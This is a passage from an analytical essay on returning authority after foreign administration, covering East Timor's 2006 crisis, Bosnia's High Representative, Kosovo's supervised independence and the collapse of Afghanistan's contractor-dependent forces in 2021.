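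Vieira de Mello could still overrule the cabinet, and in December 2000 its Timorese members threatened to resign. They complained that they had no support staff and that foreigners were making most of the decisions. They described themselves as "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic". Seven months later the United Nations told the Security Council that the cabinet was effective and cohesive, but UNTAET was reporting on its own work.

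Fretilin, the party that had declared independence in 1975, won 55 of the 88 seats in a constituent assembly elected in August 2001. An all-Timorese cabinet took office under the Fretilin leader Mari Alkatiri, though its decisions still needed Vieira de Mello's approval. By independence on 20 May 2002, Timorese ministers had run a complete government for about eight months and had never held final authority.

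### The advisers who stayed in key posts

The successor mission, UNMISET, included 100 civilian advisers whose job was to keep the new state working. Of these, 42 were in finance and central services, 27 in the internal systems of ministries, 17 in essential services such as water and power, and 14 in the legal system. Donors were to pay for another 209 advisers to build skills over a longer period. After 20 months, donors had filled only 118 of those posts, and the average number of advisers at work was 63.

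The UN intended advisers to train their Timorese colleagues on the job. Hasegawa reports that in most cases the advisers did the work themselves and had little time to teach. This was probably to be expected when experts and beginners worked together under deadlines. The handover had given the Timorese authority over these jobs, but foreigners were still doing much of the work.

Hasegawa was arguing for keeping 58 advisers for another year, so he had a reason to stress what remained undone. But that motive does not easily explain his figures on the courts. In early 2004 every Timorese judge was still on probation, and the three courts outside Dili were closed most of the time. At the main prison, only 77 of 242 detainees had been sentenced, and the detention orders of 70 others had expired.

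In January 2005, after more than four years of probation, all 22 Timorese judges failed their evaluations. That left four foreign judges to hear cases, which in effect returned the courts to foreign control almost three years after independence. Language may explain part of the failure, because most educated Timorese of working age had studied in Indonesian and the new state had made Portuguese an official language.

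The police looked more successful. The UN trained just over 3,000 officers, handed over policing in the last district, Dili, in December 2003, and gave up its remaining police powers in May 2004. But at first, new recruits trained for only three months, and Timorese who had served in the Indonesian police trained for only four weeks. In February 2004, Hasegawa warned that nobody had clearly defined the separate roles of the police and the army, and that their members were already clashing.

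### How the police and army broke apart in 2006

In late 2000, under pressure from Gusmão, UNTAET let the former guerrilla army, Falintil, choose the soldiers for the new defence force. This shut out the leaders of Fretilin, with which Gusmão had broken in 1987. UNTAET recruited the police itself, starting with Timorese who had worked for the Indonesian police, and many former fighters resented this.

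After independence, Gusmão was president and Alkatiri was prime minister. Alkatiri's ally Rogerio Lobato, the interior minister, equipped special police units with military weapons. The government could not obtain such weapons while the UN was in charge of policing, but 180 assault rifles arrived the day after the UN's authority over policing ended.

The crisis began in the army. In January 2006, 159 soldiers signed a petition complaining that easterners in the force discriminated against westerners. Hundreds left their barracks, and in March the army commander announced the dismissal of 594 people. According to the United Nations (2006) commission of inquiry, about 200 of them had been absent without leave for months or years and had not joined the protest. In a public speech, Gusmão called the dismissals unjust. Most people who discussed the speech with the commission thought it had deepened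 the division.

On 28 April, the last day of a demonstration by the dismissed soldiers, a crowd attacked the government's headquarters. The police lines broke almost immediately and many officers fled. That evening Alkatiri and several ministers sent in the army without a written order or the president's agreement, although the law required such procedures. A rumour that soldiers had massacred 60 people brought several hundred protesters onto the streets of a western town, where some of them killed a police officer. The commission found that no massacre had happened.

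In May the commander of the military police deserted with some of his men and their weapons. Lobato gave police guns to civilians, and the army also armed civilians. On 24 May the police chief left Dili and could not be reached, so no senior officer was in control. Soldiers attacked police headquarters the next day. UN staff negotiated a ceasefire and were leading unarmed police out when soldiers opened fire and killed eight officers, according to Human Rights Watch's *East Timor*.

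The crisis killed at least 37 people and drove 155,000, about 15 percent of the population, from their homes, according to UN News' *UN commission of inquiry issues report on violent crisis that shook Timor-Leste* (2006). *A Detour in the Local Turn* (Simangan, 2017) puts the toll at 38 dead, 69 wounded and more than 150,000 displaced.

The country's leaders asked Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal for troops and police on 24 May, and an Australian-led force arrived the next day. Alkatiri resigned in June, and Ramos-Horta succeeded him. The UN had been about to close its last small political office, but instead it sent a large new mission in August, took over policing again and stayed until December 2012. This was re-delegation on a national scale, two years after the UN had handed control of the police to the government.

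The breakdown was still narrower than the Congo's in 1960. A few court staff kept holding detention hearings, and the government appointed committees to investigate the deaths, the damage and the soldiers' complaints.

### Recovery after the second intervention

The UN screened and retrained the police, and the force has since placed an officer in every village to work with community leaders. According to Asia Foundation surveys cited in *Trajectories of Twenty Years of State-building in Timor-Leste* (Uesugi, 2021), public confidence in the police has risen significantly since 2015, nine years after the collapse.

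Money also helped to restore order. Timor-Leste has offshore oil and gas, and in 2005 it set up a fund to manage the income. The government drew on that fund to pay displaced families to go home and to compensate the dismissed soldiers. It also gave veterans of the resistance generous pensions. Most governments recovering from a crisis could not afford this. The country now depends heavily on petroleum, like the rentier states described earlier, and research that Uesugi summarises links this income to patronage and corruption.

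Uesugi judges that civil servants have become more capable over two decades of training. This is plausible, but he gives no measure of how well ministries perform. In the same collection, Joanne Wallis and Guteriano Neves find that UNTAET's focus on central institutions held back local government, and that power stayed with a small elite.

The courts recovered more slowly. In 2006 four foreign judges sat in the district courts and two in the court of appeal. Eleven Timorese judges had just finished the classroom part of their training and asked to start with simple cases. Foreigners were still serving in the courts in October 2014, when the government suddenly ended the contracts of all foreign judges, prosecutors and court advisers. It soon ordered several of them to leave within 48 hours.

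Gusmão, by then prime minister, blamed the foreigners for costly defeats in tax disputes with oil companies. Critics noted that the courts were also handling corruption cases against members of his government. The decision gave the courts back to Timorese judges, but it may have made them more cautious about ruling against ministers. Ending a dependence on outsiders can also remove a check on the government.

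Elections have gone better. Timorese headed and staffed all 13 district electoral offices for the presidential vote in April 2002, while foreign officials advised them and helped with logistics. The country has since held presidential elections every five years and parliamentary elections in 2007, 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2023. The last three parliamentary elections took place after the UN had left.

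Governments have changed as a result, although the same few people keep returning to office. Ramos-Horta won the presidency again in 2022, and Gusmão became prime minister again in 2023, more than twenty years after independence. The voters' choices have been real, but they are weak evidence of whether the next generation can run the state.

### Competing explanations for the 2006 collapse

Chopra (2002), in *Building State Failure in East Timor*, blames the new state's weakness on the exclusion of Timorese from government. He argues that UNTAET took sovereignty for itself, assumed that local people lacked the skills to govern, did not pass authority down to the districts, and left no room for peaceful opposition. If he is right, the institutions in which Timorese took the least part should have been the weakest after independence. He published this four years before the 2006 crisis, so he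 could not have fitted the argument to it.

Much of the evidence supports his view. UN officials had kept finance, justice and the police for themselves in the mixed cabinet, and these areas later needed foreign advisers, judges and troops. Timorese did the work of running elections from early on, and the elections went well. But the UN had kept those three areas partly because so few Timorese had experience in them, so a shortage of skills could have caused both the exclusion of Timorese and the later weakness.

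The army is a bigger problem for Chopra's explanation, because the crisis began there even though Timorese commanders had more control over recruitment than in any other new institution. Exclusion can still explain the crisis if it includes some Timorese excluding others. But then giving local leaders more power would not have been enough, because it also mattered which leaders received it.

Lemay-Hebert traces the trouble to UN officials' idea that East Timor, like Kosovo, which the UN also governed, was an "empty shell" that they had to fill with institutions. But a resistance coalition had already appointed representatives at every level in East Timor, and UNTAET staff reported that the coalition was distributing food efficiently in two districts. The staff still recommended that UNTAET take over, so that people would see who was in charge.

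This account predicts that people would keep using the institutions they already had and distrust the new ones. A 2003 survey supports this, with about 84 percent of respondents finding traditional justice easier to understand than the courts and 75 percent finding it faster and more efficient. The recovery of the police also fits the account, since they gained trust while working through village leaders. But distrust of the courts does not explain why soldiers and police officers shot at each other in May 2006. Village elders also could not have run a treasury, so some parts of the new government had less substance than others.

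Simangan gives more weight to an old conflict among Timorese leaders. Gusmão and Alkatiri had disagreed since the 1980s about whether Fretilin alone should represent the nation, and each had influence over one of the armed forces. This account predicts violence between those forces while the two leaders were competing, with much less damage to other parts of the state, which is close to what happened. It explains where and when the collapse occurred better than the other two accounts do.

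The UN still contributed to the crisis by letting one side select the army and by building the police in a hurry. The quarrel spread into both forces, which were too weak to contain it. The UN inquiry also attributed the crisis largely to fragile institutions and a weak rule of law, but it traced the leaders' rivalry back to the resistance.

Uesugi accepts that the police failed in 2006 but argues that scholars judged the whole project too early. If the original design was sound and needed only time, its main institutions should eventually have worked without replacement. The police and army that the UN created still exist, and he finds them effective. But they recovered after another six years of UN presence, a thorough reform of the police and large payments from oil income. This is good evidence that a second attempt can work, though it doesn't show that the 2002 handback would have succeeded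 if everyone had waited. Wallis and Neves, writing nineteen years after independence, still find most of the early criticism accurate.

### Capacity, expertise and legitimacy after the handback

The state's capacity for routine work grew quickly. In its first year the border service collected almost 40 percent more revenue than expected, though donors still paid for about 60 percent of the government's budget. The administration had filled 91 percent of its posts by the end of 2001. The police later reached their full planned strength of 3,000, but in May 2006 the fully staffed force had nobody in command.

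Local expertise took much longer to develop than the United Nations had planned. In 2001 it expected the new government to need foreign professionals in critical posts for no more than two years. A UN Development Programme study the same year set out phases of training lasting up to 15 years. The longer estimate was closer, since foreign judges were still working in the courts 12 years after independence. Some of this delay was unavoidable because, as Hasegawa points out, law, medicine and finance require years of academic study, which working beside an adviser cannot replace.

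Competence alone did not secure legitimacy. The UN could pay salaries and rebuild schools, and most people had welcomed it, but within months Timorese leaders were demanding that it leave. Those leaders had gained great personal authority in the resistance, but it did not pass automatically to the offices they held. In 2006 the commander of the military police deserted, breaking the army's chain of command, yet he told the inquiry that he remained loyal to Gusmão.

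## Bosnia and Kosovo: outside authority that was slow to leave

Unlike East Timor and the Congo, Bosnia and Herzegovina had its own trained officials, who have run its ministries, courts and town halls since the war ended in 1995. Outsiders took on the narrower job of deciding what Bosnian politicians could not agree on, and they still have it almost 31 years later. Bosnia therefore offers evidence on whether a country can lose the ability to settle its own disputes even when its own officials run its offices.

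The war killed about 100,000 people. The Dayton Agreement that ended it left the country with two largely self-governing entities, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. They share a weak central government in which each of the three groups can block decisions. The agreement also created the High Representative, a foreign diplomat who oversees the civilian side of the peace. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations, chooses the High Representative.

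### How the Bonn powers grew

At first the High Representative could only mediate. Knaus and Martin (2003), in *Travails of the European Raj*, trace the change to May 1997, when the council let him act against broadcasts that incited violence. Peacekeepers seized Bosnian Serb television's transmitters while his office demanded that the station's managers resign. This worked surprisingly well, and in December the council met in Bonn and greatly expanded his authority. The Bonn powers let him impose laws and dismiss officials, including elected ones, whom he judged to be obstructing the peace agreement, and nobody could appeal his decisions to an independent body.

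Counts up to 2002 in this table come from Knaus and Martin, and the later ones are approximate.

| Period | Decisions | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to late 1997 | None | Mediation only |
| 1998 | 31 | Responses to specific threats to the peace, and basic state symbols such as the flag |
| 2001 | 54 | Economic and institutional laws, dismissals |
| 2002 | 153 | Overhaul of the courts, economic laws, dismissals |
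| 2003 to 2005 | Roughly 100 a year or more | A criminal code, state institutions, mass dismissals |
| 2011 to mid-2021 | Very few | Mostly lifting old bans on individuals |
| Mid-2021 to mid-2026 | Many fewer than in 2002 | Election rules, annulment of Republika Srpska laws |

A ban on one local official and an entire criminal code each count as one decision in these totals, so they are a rough guide to how much the High Representative was governing. The totals also rose less steadily than Knaus and Martin suggest when they write that each High Representative used the powers more than the last. They put Wolfgang Petritsch, who served from 1999 to 2002, at an average of about twelve decisions a month, but 54 in a year is fewer than five a month.

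By the end of 2002, High Representatives had dismissed more than a hundred people. One was Mile Marceta, the Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Croat extremists had beaten him. In the dismissal order, the High Representative praised his contribution but removed him because the attack and continuing threats had kept him from his daily duties. Petritsch's successor, Paddy Ashdown, dismissed 60 elected politicians on a single day in June 2004, according to the Belfer Center.

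The treatment of judges shows how the High Representative came to use his powers for convenience. In 2000 he imposed a system for investigating complaints against judges and prosecutors. His office scrapped it after it had removed only six people nationwide, and made every judge and prosecutor resign and reapply, including judges who had passed a review and been promised life tenure. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, objected that this amounted to disciplinary action without the usual protections.

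### The dependency argument and the reply

Knaus and Martin mainly object that nobody could check this power, but they also argue that it encouraged dependency. A Bosnian politician who compromises with another ethnic group risks losing votes in his own. If the High Representative will settle the matter anyway, the politician can leave it to him, benefit from the law and avoid the blame. Politicians who do this get little practice at bargaining, and the lack of agreements becomes a reason to impose the next law.

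Their best evidence comes from November 2000, when the Alliance for Change, a coalition of non-nationalist parties, won enough seats to try to govern. Western governments had openly supported it. The day after the election, the High Representative imposed ten laws. Key parties in the Alliance then told his office that they would form a government only if he took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One party wrote that it would join only if he agreed to penalise anyone who obstructed change. One of his senior officials complained in an email that local parties were trying to use the office's powers against their opponents.

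This episode is evidence that politicians passed difficult decisions upwards when they could, but not that they would have made those decisions themselves if he had refused.

Ashdown replied to this kind of criticism by arguing that deadlock came first. He told parliament in December 2002, "The less you reform, the more I will have to." Some imposed laws did break deadlocks. Local authorities had been obstructing the return of homes to people displaced by the war, so in 1999 Petritsch imposed common rules for the process. Within about five years, officials had settled more than 90 percent of over 200,000 claims.

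Deadlock explains the later rise in decisions less well. The number of decisions almost tripled between 2001 and 2002, although the friendly Alliance was in office for most of both years. A new High Representative with an ambitious programme seems at least as likely a cause.

The article drew quick responses. Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, argued that the lack of protest suggested most Bosnians tacitly agreed with the imposed laws and dismissals. That may be right about the public, since some Sarajevo newspapers did call for more foreign control. The lack of protest is weaker evidence that officials agreed. In May 2002 the High Representative suspended ten judges, a prosecutor and a deputy justice minister, and hardly any judge then spoke against his plans. Bieber (2003), in *Far From Raj*, took a middle position, arguing that the High Representative should start and facilitate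 reform that Bosnians carry out themselves.

### What happened when the powers were little used

If dependency were the main cause of deadlock, Bosnian politicians should have compromised more when nobody was likely to decide for them. If instead deadlock were the main cause of the interventions, it should have continued or got worse then.

The period before the Bonn powers supports the second view. In 1996 and 1997 wartime leaders obstructed the new institutions and blocked refugees from returning, even though no outsider could impose a solution. But the fighting had only just stopped, so those years are a harsh test of whether Bosnians could compromise.

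Christian Schwarz-Schilling took over from Ashdown in early 2006 and promised to use the powers sparingly. That April, constitutional reforms that would have strengthened the central government fell two votes short in parliament. A nationalist election campaign followed. Those who agree with Knaus and Martin could fairly answer that politicians don't unlearn a habit in a year, particularly when the next High Representative may take a different view. His successor did take a different view, and imposed new voting rules on the central government in October 2007.

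The decade from 2011 is a better test because it lasted longer, and its results were mixed. At the end of 2011, after more than a year of talks, party leaders agreed on a central government and on laws covering state aid and a census. In 2020 they settled a dispute over Mostar's election rules, which allowed the city to hold its first local election in twelve years. They had also passed the laws the EU required for visa-free travel, which began in December 2010.

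They achieved much less on the division of power between the ethnic groups. After its 2018 election, the Federation went a full four-year term without forming a new government, so the old one stayed in office. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia could not bar Jews, Roma and others outside the three main groups from the presidency, but the parties did not agree on a constitutional change to comply. Republika Srpska's leader, Milorad Dodik, challenged the central state more openly, holding a referendum in 2016 in defiance of the Constitutional Court.

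These years suggest that Bosnian politicians could bargain when a deal brought a reward that voters would notice, such as travel without visas. Imposed laws probably made some of them try less hard to compromise, but the underlying conflict was older than the High Representative's powers and survived a decade in which he hardly used them. This evidence is limited, because he kept those powers throughout, and a party that expected him to use them again had a reason to wait.

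The High Representative did return to using these powers. In July 2021 the outgoing High Representative, Valentin Inzko, imposed a ban on denying genocide, and his successor, Christian Schmidt, changed the Federation's election rules on election night in 2022. In 2023 Schmidt made it a crime to defy the High Representative's decisions. In February 2025 Bosnia's state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison for defying them and banned him from office for six years. The law creating that court was one of the ten that Petritsch had imposed in November 2000, although parliament later adopted it.

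### Why the office kept missing its closing date

In June 2006 the Peace Implementation Council decided to close the Office of the High Representative a year later. In February 2007, with reforms stalled and the future of neighbouring Kosovo unsettled, it moved the date to June 2008. In February 2008 it dropped the date and set conditions for closure instead.

These conditions are known as the 5+2 agenda. The five objectives are to divide state property between the levels of government, settle the ownership of military property, complete the arrangements for the self-governing district of Brčko, secure stable public finances and entrench the rule of law. The other two conditions are a signed association agreement with the EU, which Bosnia had by June 2008, and a finding by the Steering Board that the country fully complies with the peace agreement.

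Some of the remaining conditions are concrete, but meeting them requires agreement among parties that disagree about whether the office should close. Republika Srpska's leaders want the office closed but also want public land and buildings to belong to the entities. Many Bosniak politicians see the office as protection against secession, so they have less reason to hurry a settlement that would help close it. Katić's *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška* found that in 2026 some parties supported the office, others opposed it and others wanted to move it to Brussels. The ownership of state property was still unresolved that May, and Schmidt called the issue a major obstacle to investment.

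The final condition would be hard to meet even with goodwill, because the Steering Board can always point to a new problem. Before the 5+2 agenda existed, Knaus and Martin had noticed that the office's reasons for staying had moved from paramilitary violence to nationalist parties, and then to crime and corruption. Since 2008 the danger of secession has been a more serious reason, but the board still decides whether that danger justifies keeping the office open.

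Imposed laws also complicate an exit. When the Steering Board temporarily replaced Schmidt, it promised "legal certainty regarding all decisions enacted by previous High Representatives", according to OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026). A government that wanted to close the office would need to say which of several hundred decisions still stood and who could change them.

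### An office with no permanent head in late 2026

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. His office called it a personal decision, but media reports cited in Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) suggested that the United States had pressed him to resign. In October 2025, Just Security reported, an American diplomat had already told the Security Council that the United States was "no longer pursuing nation-building". In May 2026 the United States called for a successor with far fewer responsibilities, who would hand the running of state institutions to local leaders, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says*. Russia wanted the office closed immediately, and China also objected to prolonging the arrangement.

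The governments on the Steering Board, which had long criticised Bosnia's politicians for deadlock, then failed to agree on the next High Representative. *Europe and US clash over name* (Spahic, 2026) reported that the United States insisted on Antonio Zanardi Landi, with support from Italy and the board's traditional non-European partners, but other European countries would not accept him. On 1 July Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative. The board aimed to appoint a successor by 14 July, but on that day it left Crishock in place. It still had no agreement on 30 October, according to Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026).

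The office therefore still exists and keeps its legal powers. Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026) reported that most Security Council members backed the office and its executive powers in the October debate. But those who support keeping it for now often also support closing it eventually. In July the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that the EU, like the United States, wanted the office closed, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed a last High Representative with one task and a firm deadline, in an article covered by Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026).

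Crishock's first report to the UN contained evidence for each side. Crishock warned that Republika Srpska's policies could lead to the country's de facto breakup, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026). The report also described a mostly calm general election on 4 October, the first with electronic voter identification and ballot scanners nationwide. Slobodna Bosna's *Oglasio se OHR* (2026), which reprints the report, says that manual counts differed only slightly from the electronic results. Schmidt had imposed the rules for the technology in 2024, but Bosnians ran the election. The office plans its next report for May 2027, so it seems to expect to stay open until then.

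### Kosovo and "standards before status"

In June 1999, a few months before it took over East Timor, the UN became the government of Kosovo. NATO bombing had forced Serbian troops out of the province, whose population is about 90 percent Albanian. The Security Council left open whether Kosovo would become independent. Kosovo elected an assembly in 2001, but the UN mission kept final authority and reserved policing, justice and foreign relations for itself.

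In April 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, announced that Kosovo would have to meet a set of standards before talks on its status could begin, a policy that became known as "standards before status". The standards covered eight areas: working democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, refugee returns and minority rights, the economy, property rights, dialogue with Serbia, and the conduct of a civil emergency corps that many former guerrillas had joined. The mission would assess progress, and in late 2003 the UN and its main partners scheduled the first full review for mid-2005.

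The policy gave Kosovo's leaders a reason to treat minorities better, since most of their voters wanted independence. But success under it depended partly on matters the leaders did not control. The UN mission ran the police and the courts, Serbia could refuse to talk, and displaced Serbs could decide that returning was unsafe. The mission was also assessing its own work, and it remained in charge in the meantime.

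On 17 and 18 March 2004, after reports that Serbs had caused the drowning of three Albanian boys, tens of thousands of people rioted across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, and crowds burned hundreds of homes and about 30 Orthodox churches and monasteries. More than 4,000 people, most of them Serbs, fled. International police and NATO troops failed to protect many of them.

The UN moved toward status talks after the riots, even though the riots proved, on a strict reading of the standards, that Kosovo was not ready. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat whom the secretary-general asked to investigate, found that the standards policy lacked credibility. He recommended concentrating on a few urgent standards while preparing for the talks. In October 2005 he reported that Kosovo's progress remained uneven, with particularly poor results on minorities and the rule of law, but that the talks should begin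 anyway. The Security Council agreed within weeks.

Rioters probably learned that violence could change a timetable that good behaviour had not. The riots probably also showed that leaving people without a decision for years was dangerous. An earlier, fixed review date might have reduced that danger without rewarding the violence.

### Independence with a supervisor

The UN's mediator, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, proposed supervised independence for Kosovo in 2007. Russia, which supported Serbia, blocked the plan in the Security Council. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008 and still promised to follow the plan. A group of countries that supported independence appointed a Dutch diplomat, Pieter Feith, as International Civilian Representative. Like the High Representative in Bosnia, he could annul laws and remove officials.

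His mandate was easier to finish. The plan listed laws to pass and new municipalities to create, many of them with Serb majorities, and required a first review of his powers within two years. Kosovo's governing majority was willing and able to complete most of the list itself. His supervisors declared the task complete, and outside supervision of Kosovo ended on 10 September 2012, after four and a half years.

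Bosnia and Kosovo also differed in public support for the state. Most people in Kosovo wanted the new state to exist, whereas many Bosnian Serbs have never accepted the central state in Sarajevo, so the list alone does not fully explain the different outcomes.

Much foreign authority also remained after supervision ended. EU judges and prosecutors kept executive powers until 2018, and NATO-led troops stayed. In 2015 Kosovo's assembly created a special court in The Hague, with only foreign judges, to try former guerrillas. Kosovo's government never gained firm control of the Serb-majority north, where Serb police officers, judges and mayors resigned together in November 2022.

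Kosovo's politicians have had to resolve their own deadlocks. After an election in February 2025, parliament failed more than 50 times to complete its opening session. No foreign official could end the deadlock by decree, and Kosovo held another election in December.

### Who should judge readiness

Knaus and Martin compare the High Representative with the dictators of the Roman republic, who received emergency powers for a stated purpose and for at most six months. A dictator who stayed longer became an outlaw. In Bosnia, the High Representative interpreted his own mandate. He answered to a council that he chaired, and his office normally drafted the council's report. Knaus and Martin wanted elected legislators to help review past dismissals and the laws that High Representatives had imposed. They also wanted an independent body to hold public hearings in Bosnia on whether to abolish the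 powers.

A careful administrator with no bad motives could judge a country unready every year and recommend staying another. If he leaves too early and violence follows, everyone will know to blame him, but if he stays too long and politicians lose practice at governing, nobody can trace that loss to a particular decision of his.

Letting local leaders judge whether Bosnia is ready wouldn't remove the bias. Dodik's party has good reason to say it is, since the office is one of the obstacles to the party's plans. Serbia, which has close ties to Republika Srpska, told the Security Council in May 2026 that relying on outside intervention reduces the incentive to compromise, though Knaus and Martin had already made the same point.

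Eide had some of the independence that they wanted, because he came from outside the mission he was reviewing. In his 2005 report, he also considered a better question than how far Kosovo was from good government, which is what the standards measured. He considered whether more years of waiting would bring it closer, since an institution that isn't ready to govern can still be unlikely to improve until it has the responsibility.

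An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to those who want to stay, but it doesn't guarantee that they will leave. The mandate of the EU's military force in Bosnia expires every year, and the Security Council has renewed it every time since 2004, most recently by a unanimous vote on 30 October 2026. The High Representative's mandate has no expiry date. In 2021 Russia and China proposed closing his office after one more year, but the other thirteen members of the Security Council abstained and the draft failed. So when the Steering Board could not agree on a successor in 2026, the office carried on under an acting head. If the mandate had needed renewal by consensus, the same disagreement would have closed the office.

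## Afghanistan in 2021: formal authority without the means to use it

Afghanistan was a sovereign state with an elected president, a parliament and its own ministers. Unlike Bosnia, where the High Representative can impose laws, it had no foreign official with that power. But it relied on foreigners for much of its defense, and its government collapsed in August 2021, within weeks of their departure. Although no foreign administration was handing over power, the case is relevant because Afghans, like the imaginary benefits agency, had formal authority all along but lacked the means to use it once the foreigners left.

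Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that the US Congress created in 2008. By mid-2021 the United States had appropriated $145 billion to rebuild Afghanistan, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022). Nearly $90 billion of this was for the army, air force and police. In its last report before it closed, SIGAR (2026) concluded that these forces collapsed quickly without a sustained American military presence.

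### The work that outsiders did

The air force was the government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled Afghanistan until 2001. Foreign contractors kept it flying. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), in December 2020 Afghans did at most 40 percent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft, and none on the American-made Black Hawk helicopters. The air force therefore depended on workers whom another government could withdraw. The US Defense Department pointed out that the American military also uses maintenance contractors, but those contractors are American.

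Soldiers on the ground depended on the aircraft too. The Taliban had cut many roads, so helicopters carried food and ammunition to isolated outposts and brought the wounded back. Afghans also reported doing only about 4 to 30 percent of the repair work on their ground vehicles, and the Defense Department had limited confidence in even those figures.

Contractors also owned the database that recorded what was in the supply depots. A former deputy interior minister, Hosna Jalil, told SIGAR that the contractors guarded its contents because the United States feared Afghan corruption. Units in the field kept paper records that nobody had linked to the database. Several former ministers and generals said they did not know what their depots held, and after the contractors left, Afghan staff had almost no way to look it up. A minister with the legal authority to issue ammunition can't use it without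 knowing where the ammunition is, and an agency whose AI supplier holds its records could face the same problem.

The personnel and pay system was American too. US officials withheld money until the army adopted it, and Afghan ministries could not change it themselves. On 14 August 2021, the day before the government fell, the system listed 112,924 police officers and showed 93.5 percent of them as present for duty.

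American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade. American officers also helped plan the operations of the Afghan commandos, the country's best soldiers, and supplied much of their intelligence.

Contractors made up 67 percent of the foreign-funded advisers in the defence and interior ministries in July 2017, and they did not necessarily know how to run a security ministry. Civilian ministries relied on a "second civil service" of Afghan professionals whom donors paid to do government work on contract, often for much more than an ordinary official earned. Their expertise was at least in the country, but the higher pay gave capable officials a reason to leave permanent posts, and the ministries could not afford the contract staff once the donors stopped paying.

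### Why the systems were too complex for local staff

Afghan forces started out in 2002 with mostly donated Soviet-era weapons, which needed little maintenance and which many recruits already knew how to use. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter, and in 2017 American air advisers expected them to be doing all of it by 2019.

But the Defense Department was already replacing the Mi-17 with the more complex Black Hawk. The advisers told SIGAR that the department switched for geopolitical reasons, including protests over Russia's annexation of Crimea, and because Russian spare parts were unavailable. Because of the switch, the air force would not be able to support itself until at least 2030. Two years after Black Hawk training began, the department still had no programme to teach Afghans to maintain the helicopter.

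Some of the complexity came from American trainers' habit of building a force like their own. The security analyst Jonathan Schroden told SIGAR that they preferred this to starting from what Afghans could already do. The first supply system required outposts to send requests up the chain of command, which needed computers and literate staff that many units didn't have. A simpler system, in which convoys delivered supplies based on estimated needs, worked fairly well for about a year until the Taliban cut the roads. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* describes the resulting ground forces as relying on overwhelming air superiority without an air force that could maintain, train and equip itself.

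Corruption gave the Americans a better reason to keep control. Thieves stole at least $154 million of fuel, and the Defense Department responded by buying more supplies itself. This may have saved money, but it left Afghan officials with less practice at buying and distributing supplies, and less responsibility for stopping theft.

Withdrawal deadlines also discouraged American troops from training Afghans. Presidents kept setting dates for withdrawal, so commanders needed quick victories, and American troops could do a difficult job faster than Afghans could learn it. John Nicholson, a former US commander, told SIGAR, "Maybe the coaches became the players." Contractors who maintained the C-130 transport planes had little reason to train their replacements for a different reason: they often assumed that they would never leave. The Diplomat's *SIGAR on the Unsustainability of the Afghan Air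 Force* (2022) reported that, near the end, the American air advisory command stopped tactical training and turned to managing contracts.

American measures of progress hid much of this. In August 2011 the highest rating an Afghan unit could earn was "independent with advisors". An earlier rating system discouraged improvement, because a unit that improved would lose foreign support.

Afghans learned demanding work when their training lasted long enough. Crews for the A-29, a light attack plane, trained in the United States for 15 to 30 months, and the Defense Department reported that they steadily improved at choosing targets. The commandos took a 16-week course, and then American mentors lived and fought beside them. By July 2020 the commandos carried out almost all their missions independently, but they still needed American help with supplies, and their equipment was meant for missions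 of no more than 72 hours.

### From the Doha agreement to the fall of Kabul

The United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha on 29 February 2020 under which all American troops and contractors would leave within 14 months. The Afghan government did not take part in the negotiations. American air strikes fell to 1,631 that year, almost half of them before the signing. Under American pressure, the government released 5,000 Taliban prisoners and held back its own attacks. Taliban attacks rose to 45 percent above their 2019 level.

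In December 2020, the Defense Department reported that the Afghan air force would need contractors for years. In January 2021, SIGAR warned the department that the air force could not survive an American withdrawal, partly because the United States had not trained enough support staff, according to PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout*. SIGAR also recommended a plan to keep maintenance going if the contractors had to leave, as The Hill's *Watchdog predicted collapse of Afghan air force months before US withdrawal* reported. The public could not read SIGAR's warning until after the collapse.

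In August 2019 the Afghan government held a three-day conference that produced proposals, including some on how the air force could work without foreign help, but it acted on none of them. President Ashraf Ghani doubted that the Americans would leave, since they had postponed their departure before. An official close to him told SIGAR that when commanders said Afghan forces carried out 95 percent of operations independently, Ghani assumed this included supply and reconnaissance, and that he learned otherwise only in the final months.

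On 14 April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that all troops and contractors would leave by 11 September. He later promised to make sure the Afghans had "the capacity to maintain their air force", but according to Task & Purpose's *Why Afghanistan’s security forces collapsed*, three-quarters of the American-funded aircraft mechanics left between April and June. After that, contractors could advise Afghan mechanics only remotely.

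General Haibatullah Alizai, the last army chief, told SIGAR that before June contractors could repair a damaged Black Hawk in 24 hours, but afterwards it had to be sent to Dubai for weeks or months. By the end of June, every type of aircraft was at least 25 percent past its maintenance schedule, while the air force was carrying out about 16 air strikes a day. General Sami Sadat said 60 percent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months. Some soldiers in outposts ran out of ammunition, and some of the wounded died waiting for a helicopter.

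The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. Within ten days the Taliban had taken 33 of the 34 provinces. Ghani fled on 15 August, and Taliban fighters entered the presidential palace the same day.

### Why the aircraft do not explain everything

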